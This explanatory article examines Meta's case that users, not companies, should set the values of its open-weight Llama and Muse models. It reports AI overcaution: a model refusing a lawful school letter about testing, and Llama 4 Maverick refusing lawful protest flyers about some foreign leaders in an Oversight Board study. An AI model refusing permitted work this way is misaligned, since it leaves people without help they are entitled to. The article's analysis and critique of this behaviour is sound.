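# Meta's argument that users should shape the behavior of its open-weight AI models

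## Open weights, defaults and customization

Large language models are computer programs trained on enormous amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Many of the questions people ask them have no answer that everyone would accept, such as whether a country should ban certain guns or how many immigrants it should admit. The model's answer depends on choices people made before the conversation began, and AI companies and their critics disagree about who should make those choices.

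Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has argued since 2024 that companies should release AI models in a form that others can change. In August 2026 he went further in an essay on Meta's website, *The Future is for Everyone*, arguing that an AI agent, meaning a model that acts on someone's behalf, should share "a person's goals and values, not our company's", within legal and safety limits. His argument concerns Meta's Llama models and, since 2026, a newer family named Muse. Meta has not released all of these models, but Fortune (2025) observed that it was more inclined to release its most advanced models than most other large technology companies.

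### How a model comes to answer as it does

Suppose someone asks a chat model for an essay against a proposed ban on semi-automatic rifles. The request is lawful and openly one-sided. The model might write the essay as asked, write it but add a paragraph for the other side, or decline.

The first influence is the training data. Training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until it predicts text well. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's public documents, lists the data sources for Scout and Maverick, the two Llama 4 models that Meta released: publicly available data, licensed data and material from Meta's own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's exchanges with Meta's assistant. Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image) and Maverick on about 22 trillion.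 How often arguments against gun laws appear in this data, and how good they are, depends on what millions of people wrote and on what Meta collected and kept. This mix can affect the model's answers even if nobody at Meta has an opinion about guns. The data stop at August 2024, so the model has no information about a later bill unless someone pastes it in.

A model at this stage may continue the text of a request instead of answering it. Asked for an essay on a gun law, it might write the essay or list ten more essay titles. Meta's developer documentation, *Llama 4*, illustrates this with a list that pairs English names of fruit with French ones, which the model continues through date, fig and grape to papaya and pear.

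Post-training is the later stage in which a developer teaches the model how to answer. *The Llama 4 Herd* describes three steps for Maverick. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. Before this step, Meta removed more than half of the examples that Llama models had labeled easy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grading process scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In direct preference optimization, the model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better than the other.

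The gun essay could come up in any of these steps. A sample answer may provide the essay or politely decline to write it. A grader may deduct points for one-sidedness or for an unrequested lecture. Meta sets these standards, and a company's idea of a good political answer shapes the model most directly in these steps. Training on one topic can also affect others, so a model that has learned to add a rebuttal to essays about taxes may well add one to essays about guns.

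Outsiders can then continue the training by fine-tuning the model on examples they choose. Fine-tuning uses much the same techniques as post-training and also changes the weights. A gun-rights group could train a copy on its own opinion pieces until its output favors gun rights without being instructed to, and a gun-control group could train another copy to favor gun control, both without changing Meta's original. Whoever fine-tunes a copy decides how it behaves, but starts from a model whose behavior Meta chose.

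A system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, takes less work than changing the weights. Meta publishes a suggested one for Llama 4 as a template for developers to adapt. It tells the model to write in whatever voice or perspective people ask for and never to lecture them about being nicer or more inclusive, and it adds "do not refuse political prompts". With these instructions, the model should write the essay without moralizing. A company that runs a homework service for schools could delete them and, without changing the weights, tell the model to outline both cases but leave the writing to the pupil.

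The template may also be evidence about the earlier stages. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) that system prompts like this one sometimes reveal problems that a model had after training. If that is true here, Llama 4 still tended to refuse political requests after training, and Meta relied on a few lines of instructions, which developers may not use, to correct this. This is an inference from the prompt's wording, which is not enough to confirm it.

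Many products add a safety filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. Meta offers one, Llama Guard 4, which is itself a model and sorts messages by type of hazard. An essay about gun policy should pass, but an operator who sets a filter to catch anything about weapons could block it, even if the model would write it. The operator of the service decides what the filter blocks, and someone who runs the model on their own machines can leave the filter out.

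That last possibility affects how Meta trains a model before releasing it. When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, its engineers explained in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that this version had extra safety post-training because it had to withstand misuse without a surrounding system's guardrails. (PyTorch is a software library, created at Meta, that many developers use to train models.) So a company that gives up control of the filter has a reason to build more of its own judgment into the weights. This may make no difference for most political essays, but it means that an open release can contain more of the maker's decisions than the hosted version of the same model.

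The license determines who may lawfully change the model. The Llama 4 license, for instance, does not grant rights to people and companies based in the European Union, except as end users of products that contain the models. A newspaper based in Berlin could therefore use another company's Llama 4 product but could not lawfully fine-tune the model itself.

### Meta, developers and end users

Writers on both sides of the argument use the word "users" for both developers and end users, who have very different powers. Meta picks the training data, does the post-training and writes the license. Developers are the people and organizations that build products on the model, and they control the system prompt, the filter and any fine-tuning. End users talk to the finished product. They usually cannot reach the weights or see the system prompt, so they control only their own side of the conversation.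 They can ask for a fiercer essay, or one without caveats, but choices made by Meta or the developer may prevent it.

Llama 4's message format has this division built in. The developer writes rules and context in a "system" role, and the end user writes messages in a separate "user" role.

The same person or company can hold more than one of these roles. A hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home is both developer and end user, and probably best fits the idea of a user who controls the model's behavior. Meta also holds two roles when it puts a model into its own assistant, because it then writes the system prompt.

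The interests of developers and end users can also conflict. The pupil who wants an essay against the rifle ban and the school service that will not supply it are both "users" of Llama 4. Because Meta released the weights, the service was free to refuse. The 2026 essay's passage about a person's goals and values plainly concerns end users like the pupil, but releasing weights gives power first to developers. Whether that power reaches end users depends on what developers do with it.

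### Why there is always a default

A default is how a model behaves before anyone other than its maker changes that behavior. Any such change is a customization, such as the gun-rights group's fine-tuning or the school's system prompt.

No company can release a chat model without a default, because the weights are fixed once training ends and any request will produce some response. Asked for the rifle essay, the model might write it, refuse, ask what it is for, or offer a balanced summary, and whichever it does is its default. Skipping post-training would not remove the default, because the training data would then determine the response, less predictably. Leaving the system prompt empty would not remove it either, since the model would still respond in some particular way. A company can try to make its default modest or easy to override, but it has to pick one, and users who change nothing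 will get it.

Meta may be right that users should be able to change a model's behavior, but this doesn't settle how the model should behave for people who never change it, which Meta still has to decide.

Which behavior counts as the default is also not always obvious. Llama 4 with Meta's suggested system prompt may accept a political request that Llama 4 with no system prompt declines, and both come from Meta. One name can even cover more than one model. Maverick's high place on LMArena, a public ranking of chat models, belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Willison at first mistook for the released model and later corrected. Anyone who reports how "Llama 4" handles a contested question needs to specify the version and the system prompt.

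### Open weights, closed models and open source

People can use a closed model only through its maker's service or an approved host, and they do not receive its weights. Customers may be able to write a system prompt, and some makers sell a fine-tuning service, but the maker sets the terms and can change or withdraw the model. Meta's first Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. Outside Meta's own products, it was available only to selected partners in a private preview, which made it more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, according to Fortune (2026).

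Anyone may download an open-weight model, run it and modify it under a license. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists four places to download that model and seven platforms that will run it for a customer. A developer who rents it from a platform may notice little difference from a closed model day to day, but a developer who dislikes how the platform runs it can use the same weights on a competitor's platform or its own machines. Meta is keeping Muse Wonder, a more advanced system, proprietary, as Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

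Zuckerberg generally calls Meta's releases "open source", and many people who work on open-source software object. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the term's standard definition, expects a license to let anyone use, study, modify and share a program for any purpose. It holds that the Llama licenses fail this test because of restrictions such as excluding European developers and requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

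The complaint covers missing code and data as well as the license. In *Case-in-Point*, an OSI forum discussion of Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, one contributor listed what else Meta would have to release for Llama to qualify, including the code for training and data preparation, links to all the public data, the origin of any other data that others could obtain, and a detailed description of the private data. *The Open Source AI Lie*, an essay on a programmer's blog, compares weights without training data to a compiled program, a machine-readable file distributed without its source code. The comparison fits studying the weights better than modifying them, since fine-tuning makes them much easier to modify than most compiled programs. A developer who finds that Llama 4 writes a weak essay against the rifle ban can train a copy to write a better one, but cannot search the training data to find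 out why the first was weak.

Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative alleged that Meta may be "abusing" the term "open source" to benefit from rules that are lighter for open-source models, according to The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community over its Llama models* (2024). The European Union's AI Act, which had just become law, contains exceptions for open-source models.

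Meta's side of the argument has some merit. Another contributor to *Case-in-Point*, who agreed that the license is not open source, allowed that Zuckerberg might regard the OSI's definition as applying only to source code, not to language models. The contributor added that in some jurisdictions copyright does not cover the results of AI training at all, so it is unclear what an open-source license for weights would achieve. Meta's own usage is still unsettled. In October 2026, PyTorch described Muse Spark Open as an "open-weights model" and, a paragraph later, as an "open source choice". "Open weights" is the more exact term, and Willison uses it for Llama as well.

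### Chronology

- July 2024: Zuckerberg published a letter that called open-source AI "necessary for a positive AI future", a line that Fortune quoted a year later.
- April 2025: Meta released Llama 4 and stated that it was training the models to lose a left-leaning bias and to present both sides of contested questions.
- July 2025: Zuckerberg took a more cautious line in a new letter about superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.
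- August 10, 2026: Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, which Fortune (2026) put at 6,500 words, on the day that Meta launched Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough for a laptop.
- October 15, 2026: Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open under a license with some commercial limits.

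## The case against one company choosing a model's values

Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter and August 2026 essay both defend models that other people can change, but for different reasons, and a reader could accept either reason and reject the other. In the letter, he worries about businesses and governments depending on a model they do not control. In the essay, he objects to a company choosing a model's values.

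### The 2024 letter

Zuckerberg's main comparison is with Linux, the open-source operating system. Large technology companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, an older system, and few people expected a free alternative to beat them. He says Linux won because developers could modify it freely and it cost less. It now underlies most cloud computing and most phones, and he expected AI to develop the same way.

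He then says that developers, chief executives and government officials tell him they want to train models on their own data, keep that data private and run the trained models cheaply. They also want to "control our own destiny" and not depend on the seller of a closed model.

Meta's apps reach many people through Apple's phones, and Zuckerberg complained in the letter about Apple's fees, rules and the features it had blocked. He called this experience a "major reason" for his push for open AI, as Shibu (2024) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason' He's Pushing*. Shibu also reported a public aim, to keep a few companies from holding most of the power.

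The letter argues that users should be able to modify models and avoid depending on a supplier, but it never mentions a model's values. A hospital could agree with the whole letter because it wants a model that can read its records and will keep working if the supplier goes bankrupt, yet have no objection to how the supplier taught the model to discuss abortion or gun laws.

### LeCun's comparison with a free press

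Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument about values on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. They were discussing Google's Gemini, whose image generator had recently been ridiculed for historically inaccurate pictures. LeCun said that nobody can build an unbiased assistant because people disagree about what counts as bias, which is not a technical problem. An answer that one group finds neutral will seem slanted to another. His remedy was to have many assistants, just as democracies protect a free press with many newspapers rather than search for a single unbiased one, so that no one source controls what people learn.

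LeCun thought this would matter more for AI assistants than for newspapers, because people would soon get most of their information through assistants. Only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, so he wanted them to release their models for others to adapt to their own languages, cultures and values. Zuckerberg expressed a similar view in June 2024, when he told the YouTuber Kallaway that there should be many AIs reflecting people's different interests.

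The press comparison supports less than Meta later claimed. People can choose which newspaper to read, but they don't decide what it prints. A dozen organizations offering models with different values would be enough for LeCun's argument, as long as people could switch between them. Zuckerberg's essay goes further, since he wants the agent to take its values from the individual user.

### The argument of the 2026 essay

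The essay that Meta published also covers jobs, data centers and export controls. The part about values comes down to four claims:

1. People's values conflict. "Humanity is not a monoculture", Zuckerberg writes, and people would make different tradeoffs on important issues.
2. Any single superintelligence would have to rank some of these values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
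3. An agent should therefore share the goals and values of the person it works for, and not those of the company that made it, within legal and safety boundaries.
4. Many agents with different aims will compete with and check one another, and this balance of power will keep people safe.

Zuckerberg gives one example of the approach he opposes. He says a leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He does not name the model or give the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell whether training, a system prompt or chance produced the refusal. If it happened as he describes, it is a clear case of a model's built-in values blocking a lawful, ordinary task.

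The critics do not dispute that people's values conflict. Their objections start with the step from conflicting values to a ranking.

### Shared rules and OpenAI's Model Spec

Whether a model has to rank people's values depends on what it does. A superintelligence that ran a country's schools would have to decide whether pupils take standardized tests, and some parents would not get the policy they wanted. A model that only drafts letters can avoid that decision, because it can write a letter praising testing for one school and a letter opposing it for another. Zuckerberg's second claim is strong for the system that runs the schools, but the refused letter only involved drafting.

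A company could therefore keep a short list of rules for everyone and leave the rest adjustable. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, takes this approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published the current version on October 29, 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "chain of command", the order in which instructions take priority, fundamentally unchanged from the previous one. That earlier version, from OpenAI (2025), sets out five levels of authority:

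| Level | Who sets it | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Nobody in a conversation | No help with building biological weapons |
| System | OpenAI | Only OpenAI | Rules that vary with a user's age |
| Developer | The company building a product | OpenAI's rules | A homework service that bans finished essays |
| User | The end user, or a default in the Spec | Developers and, for defaults, users who ask explicitly | A request for a one-sided essay |
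| Guideline | A default in the Spec | Developers or users, even by implication | No swearing, until someone asks for a realistic pirate |

Root rules mostly forbid actions such as contributing to catastrophes, directly causing physical harm or breaking the law. OpenAI wrote that it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. A letter about standardized testing breaks no root rule, so a model that followed the Spec would write it. By this standard, the refusal in Zuckerberg's example is a defect that OpenAI would want to fix and does not show that a maker's rules must produce such refusals.

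OpenAI shares part of Zuckerberg's worry. In March 2026 it said that it does not train models to obey or disobey based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

The new Spec makes objectivity the default on contested questions. Users and developers can ask the model to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what they seem to want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Meta may disagree with OpenAI here, because Zuckerberg wants an agent that understands everything its owner cares about and shares the owner's values. If an owner has spent a year asking for help with a gun-rights newsletter and then asks whether a proposed rifle ban would reduce deaths, the Spec's position is that the newsletter should not tilt the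 answer. An agent that shares its owner's values might tilt it without being asked, and Zuckerberg does not say whether it should.

Meta can fairly reply that even a short list of rules is a ranking, and that OpenAI alone writes it and can edit it at any time. In the October revision, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects (unintended consequences of a model's actions) from the root level to the user level, and removed a section telling the model to love humanity. OpenAI described such cuts as retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, but whoever is right, OpenAI made the decision for everyone who uses its models.

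The rules also don't cover every situation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment when no instruction applies. It lists five: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz approves of all five but points out that they often conflict. In an unforeseen case, the model therefore has to weigh them against each other, much as Zuckerberg predicts in his second claim, and OpenAI has trained it how to do so.

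End users also rank below developers in OpenAI's scheme, so a pupil cannot overrule the homework service. OpenAI trusts the market to correct developers who are too restrictive, which is close to Zuckerberg's faith in competition. OpenAI also admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

The Model Spec does not refute the claim that a model's maker must rank values, but it greatly reduces the claim's implications. A company can limit most of its ranking to serious harms and to cases where nobody has given an instruction. Who should write that smaller set of rules is still in dispute.

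### Users' values and their limits

A practical argument for Zuckerberg's third claim, that the agent should share its user's values, is that people will not hand sensitive tasks to an agent they do not trust. They will not trust one that acts against their interests because its maker holds different values. The argument is plausible for an agent that manages someone's money or health.

Roy Austin, Meta's former vice president of civil rights, asked in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) what happens if people value bullying, harassment and misinformation, or want a strategy for oppressing a whole community. Zuckerberg would presumably reply that his proposal has legal and safety boundaries. The legal boundary is at least public and drawn by legislatures, but in the United States a great deal of cruelty and falsehood is lawful. An agent that stopped only at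 illegal acts would help a teenager write a month of humiliating messages about a classmate, as long as none of them amounted to a threat or criminal harassment.

If Meta wants its agents to refuse that request, it needs safety limits that go beyond the law, and somebody has to decide how far. In the essay, Zuckerberg gives Meta's board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. That takes the decision away from one man, but the board is still part of the company, so users don't set the limits, whether or not the limits are right. Meta has also had to set such limits on its social networks, where its Community Standards restrict bullying and hate speech. Austin contends that Meta weakened these standards under pressure from the White House.

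The third claim therefore holds only in a weaker form, that Meta would impose fewer of its values than its rivals do, or different ones. OpenAI describes its own policy the same way, so on this point the two companies differ in degree.

A company's commercial interests can also displace a user's values. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. Austin asks what will pay for them, and warns about an assistant that takes money to steer people toward advertisers' products. Such an assistant could share its user's politics and still recommend a worse product because an advertiser paid for it. Zuckerberg does not announce paid recommendations in the essay, but he does not rule them out, and advertising is Meta's main business.

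It is also hard to tell whether an agent serves its user at all. Wide adoption shows that people want a product, but it is weak evidence that the product serves their interests. Zuckerberg argues that if billions of people use and scrutinize personal agents, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests", but people may keep using things that are bad for them. In *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals*, the media researcher Brandtzaeg (2026) cites research that links heavier chatbot use with greater loneliness and emotional dependence, though lonely people may also turn to chatbots more. Meta's own products, which have billions of users, are a better counterexample. A New Mexico jury found that the company had misled users about safety and had enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. A judge then ordered it to pay $567 million toward repairing the harm,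 on top of an earlier penalty of $375 million.

People also want different things at different moments. The new Model Spec gives the example of someone who may later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but it should not treat its guess about how the person will feel later as a decision the person has already made. Zuckerberg's phrase "a person's goals and values" covers both the wish to send the email and the wish to stay on good terms with a colleague, and he does not explain which the agent should follow.

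Brandtzaeg's main objection is that some goods are collective. Schools, hospitals, reliable information and democratic procedures depend on people deciding things together, and giving each person a stronger assistant does not make those decisions. In the case of the school letter, an agent can help the principal defend testing and other agents can help parents attack it, but the school must still adopt one policy for everyone. Agents that each push harder for their owners could make agreement less likely.

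Zuckerberg could answer that agents also help people organize, draft compromises and understand the other side, and that he explicitly models his balance of power on democratic institutions. He could add that this objection does not support letting one company choose a model's values. Neither a committee at an AI lab nor a billion private agents is a democratic procedure. Brandtzaeg would agree, and supports Zuckerberg's rejection of a single central superintelligence. The objection shows that the essay leaves out public decision-making, and it counts equally against OpenAI's approach if OpenAI means its rules to replace such decisions.

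### A balance of power among agents

The safety claim rests largely on a thought experiment about lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. Zuckerberg makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacking tool could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the tool, defenders would use it to find and fix weaknesses.

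The lawyers must be roughly equal for this to work, and Zuckerberg's own plan for distributing computing power makes that doubtful. Everyone would get a free version, and people who wanted more would bid for it in a "dynamic auction", which he says will guarantee the lowest possible price. Brandtzaeg objects that "auctions allocate resources according to purchasing power, not human need". If a tenant contests an eviction by a company that owns five thousand apartments, both may pay the same low price per hour of computing, but the company can buy a thousand hours and the tenant perhaps two. Some people would have no agent at all. Austin notes that 22% of Americans lack broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access.

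Zuckerberg's argument is strongest as a comparison with the present, when many tenants go to court without a lawyer. A free AI agent would help them even if the landlord had a better one. The gap between the two agents might matter less if extra computing power stopped improving a legal argument after a certain point, but Zuckerberg offers no evidence that it would. His thought experiment also assumes a judge and a body of law that neither side controls, without which the lawyers would not balance each other.

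A more basic objection is that balancing power among a system's users does not give them power over the system itself. As Brandtzaeg argues, the companies that own the data centers will still decide which models exist, how they behave, what they cost and what people may personalize. If Meta supplied every litigant's AI lawyer, the litigants might be evenly matched, but Meta could still change all the lawyers overnight. Open weights would weaken this objection to the extent that people can run and change a model without Meta, but Zuckerberg published the essay while Meta's leading model was closed.

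He offers a partial answer: several leading labs should build models with different values, so that the labs also check one another. LeCun's comparison to a free press makes the same point. The proposal fits awkwardly with the claim that an agent's values should come from its user and not its maker, because it relies on makers to give their models different values.

Zuckerberg also concedes that the balance might fail completely. He writes that an AI that improves itself might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of power, and could then outweigh everyone else combined while using a fraction of the world's computing capacity. If one system alone had that gain, it would pull ahead with just under 1% of the world's capacity, and with 2% it would have about twice as much intelligence as everyone else combined.

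Zuckerberg's remedy is for several labs to reach self-improvement at around the same time, and for people to direct the large majority of computing power. At those ratios, a majority helps only if the gains spread quickly to the computers that people direct. He says elsewhere in the essay that competitors copy innovations within months. But he also says that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, and two months could be a long time for a system that is improving itself.

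Some critics doubt that any arrangement of this kind could work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked what makes Meta think that anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable" than people (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Aguirre wants governments to pause advanced AI development. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for "pacing" development in September 2026, and Yank-Jacobs (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* that Zuckerberg was not among them. Zuckerberg gives his reason in the essay, where he warns that slowing American releases by even a month could let foreign models race ahead. A pause might avoid the danger Aguirre describes, but only if other countries observed it too.

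### Intentional harm, unintentional harm and biological risk

In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg divided the harms of AI into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm happens when a system hurts people without its operators meaning it to, for example by giving bad health advice or, more speculatively, by copying itself out of control. He argued that open models are safer in this respect because more people can examine them. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to hurt others. He relied on large institutions to limit this harm by using their greater computing power to keep smaller actors, such as lone criminals, in check.

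The essay's safety claim mainly addresses intentional harm. Rival agents may stop a fraud or repair a security hole, but they are a poor check on a flaw they all share. If a billion personal agents are built from one Muse model that gives the same wrong advice about a drug, each can follow its owner's instructions faithfully and none will detect the mistake. Models from other labs or outside researchers who can study the weights might catch it.

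Even for intentional harm, the essay describes two different kinds of balance. In the lawyer example, safety comes from equality. In the passage on misuse, Zuckerberg writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than bad actors, and that they will sometimes have more advanced models. Giving police a better model than the public may be sensible, but it doesn't favor individuals, and elsewhere in the essay he promises a balance that does.

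Biological and chemical weapons are the hardest case for Zuckerberg's fourth claim, and Meta's essay is more cautious about them. He calls for "additional humility" because there is little historical evidence of how likely such attacks are. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he says, Meta should adjust its strategy.

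His proposals for biology rely much less on agents checking one another than his proposals for cybersecurity do. He wants governments to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, and regulators to approve new treatments faster. The difference makes sense because a defender's agent can find a hole in a program and send a repair to millions of computers within hours, but if it designs a vaccine, people still have to test, manufacture and administer it, and the disease can spread in the meantime.

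Equal access to AI protects people best where defending takes about as much time and money as attacking. For biological risk, Zuckerberg relies on laws that bind everyone and on a company that watches for harm and changes course. This is much closer to the approach he criticizes in other labs. Waiting for harmful examples is also riskier when a model's weights are public, because a company can stop offering its own service but cannot recall downloaded copies.

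## How much control open weights give to users

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can in principle change them, but developers have to notice a default before they can change it, and they also need some skill, enough hardware and a license that permits the change. End users mostly depend on what developers have done.

### The defaults that developers start with

Suppose a community group in Brisbane builds an app on Llama 4 Maverick that writes protest flyers. The group tests it by asking for flyers criticizing Donald Trump and King Charles, and it writes both. A month later, someone asks for a flyer criticizing Xi Jinping, and the app replies that it can't help with that.

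The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found this pattern in Maverick. In March 2026 the Board, a body of 20 experts that makes binding decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, put seven prompts to ten models from six companies. Two prompts asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no political opinion, and two asked for text that justified or satirized violence. Each prompt covered four targets (a high office, a named person, an institution and the government in general) in each of ten jurisdictions. The Board sent each request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

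Five of the jurisdictions actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The other five, which the Board calls permissive, are Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On the flyer and limerick prompts, the models together refused 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of requests about restrictive ones. There was no such gap on the other prompts, where the models refused 41% of opinion requests for both groups and more than 90% of requests involving violence.

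Maverick refused 30% of requests for flyers and limericks about restrictive jurisdictions and none of those about permissive ones. It wrote every flyer about Trump, King Charles and the leaders of Chile, Japan and Taiwan, and four out of five about Saudi Arabia's crown prince. It refused all five requests for flyers about each of Xi, the king of Thailand and the king of Cambodia. But it wrote every flyer about President Erdogan of Turkey, where restrictive laws are also in force, so the laws alone do not explain its refusals.

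The study cannot show whether Maverick behaves this way because of its training data, post-training, a deliberate restriction or some mixture of these, and the Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable. A protest flyer about Xi is lawful in Australia, so whatever the cause, Zuckerberg's complaint about a rival's model refusing a lawful, ordinary request also applies to Meta's own model.

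Maverick almost never refused to give a political opinion, and some of its opinions followed the same divide. Whenever it answered a question about supporting an authority in a restrictive jurisdiction, it said no, usually citing human rights. But in some answers about each of the five restrictive jurisdictions, it also told users that there were no good reasons to join a protest. Across all the models, 57% of such answers about restrictive governments mentioned risk, so concern for the user's safety may explain many of them. A refusal is visible, but a developer could easily miss this default because each answer looks reasonable by itself.

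The Board tested models rather than finished products, so it did not measure how often these defaults reach the public. But an app that passes requests to a model and displays the replies will have the model's defaults unless the developer has found the problem and corrected it.

The results also call for caution because the Board used only English, sent its requests from an Australian address and chose the jurisdictions deliberately. It counted merely neutral flyers as refusals. The report is also inconsistent about Google's Gemini 3 Flash. According to the text, the model refused no critical material, but a table shows that it refused 25% of such requests about Taiwan. The figures for Maverick are consistent.

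Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust with separate trustees, and the Board states that Meta had no role in the research. The result is not favorable to Meta, although Maverick refused far less often than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which refused 59% of the requests about restrictive jurisdictions.

Open-weight models were not necessarily more permissive by default. The three in the study, Maverick and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, refused between 30% and 35% of the critical material about restrictive jurisdictions, while Grok 4 Fast, a closed model from xAI, refused none. Open weights do give the Brisbane group more ways to fix the problem.

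### Changing the instructions

The easiest way for users to change a model's behavior is to write a new system prompt. This takes a few sentences, with no training data or extra hardware, and they can see the effect within minutes. They can use the prompt to set an app's tone, language and subject matter, or to tell the model to argue for one side. Many closed models also accept system prompts, so this kind of control does not depend on open weights.

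A system prompt works less reliably against behavior that a model learned in training. The Oversight Board gave every model the same system prompt, which included "Follow the user's instructions exactly." Maverick still refused 30% of requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions. The Board had switched off the cloud providers' additional safety filters, so these refusals probably came from the model itself.

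This is weak evidence about system prompts in general, because the Board did not compare different prompts. A more specific instruction might succeed, and Meta's suggested prompt for Llama 4 addresses political refusals directly. The Brisbane group should try that before anything more expensive.

### Changing the weights

If the prompt fails, the group can fine-tune a copy of the model. It might train the copy on several hundred flyers about leaders of many countries, including China and Thailand, so that it writes similar ones. Open weights help most at this step because Meta cannot reject the group's training examples.

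In *PoliTune* (2024), Agiza, Mostagir and Reda used fine-tuning to change models' politics. They had a large Llama 3 model select and label political texts and produce pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They then trained two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which moved the models' answers toward a chosen ideology. They adjusted only a small part of each model's weights, which kept the cost down. The experiment supports Meta's claim that outsiders can change a model's political leanings. It is weaker evidence about models a hundred times larger, where the method may work just as well but costs much more. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards.

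Meta has made the software side easier. On the day Muse Spark Open was released, PyTorch announced that TorchTitan, a free training tool, already supported supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for the model. The group would still need someone who can prepare the examples, run the training and check that the model's other answers haven't also become fiercer.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and Meta advertises that it runs at home on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with M5 Ultra chips, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. If every parameter takes one byte, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, so they need both machines. The model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token, so a computer has to read about 42 gigabytes to produce one. The chip reads memory at 1.2 terabytes a second, which limits a single machine to at most about 29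 tokens a second. That is fast enough for one person to use comfortably, and it gives anyone who can afford the machines real independence.

Training a model, however, takes much more memory than running it. Besides the weights themselves, standard training has to store how each weight should change and a running record of earlier changes. A common estimate is 16 bytes per parameter in total, or about 13 terabytes for Muse Spark Open, roughly 13 times the memory of the two desktops. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them, which avoids most of the extra storage, but the computer still has to hold the whole model. The Brisbane group would probably have to rent a server with several data-center chips.

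Muse Glimmer is much more practical for a small organization. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model meant to run on people's own machines. By the same estimates, it needs about 30 gigabytes to run and 480 to train in full, and the cheaper methods need far less. Meta made it by distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one, so it may have inherited some of the larger model's defaults. It is also likely to be less capable, so a group that wants to change Meta's best open model has to pay more to do so.

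### What the licenses allow

A developer with the skill and the hardware also needs permission. The Llama 4 license excludes developers based in the European Union and requires the largest companies to ask Meta first. Anyone who uses the model also agrees to avoid the uses prohibited by Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025). The policy refers readers to its "most recent copy" online, which suggests that Meta may revise the list after people have downloaded the weights.

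According to the Oversight Board, Meta and several other providers tell their users not to violate local laws. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, which covers an older model, makes compliance with applicable laws a condition of use. Meta can hardly invite people to break the law, but this condition limits users most in countries with the strictest speech laws. In Thailand, for example, where insulting the king is a crime, a developer who trained a model to mock him could breach the license as well as the law.

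SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026) summarizes the newer Muse Model License, which has different limits. Developers may adapt Muse Spark Open and build it into their own software for free, but they must label their products "Built with Muse Spark Open" and may not use the model for military or critical infrastructure purposes. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months.

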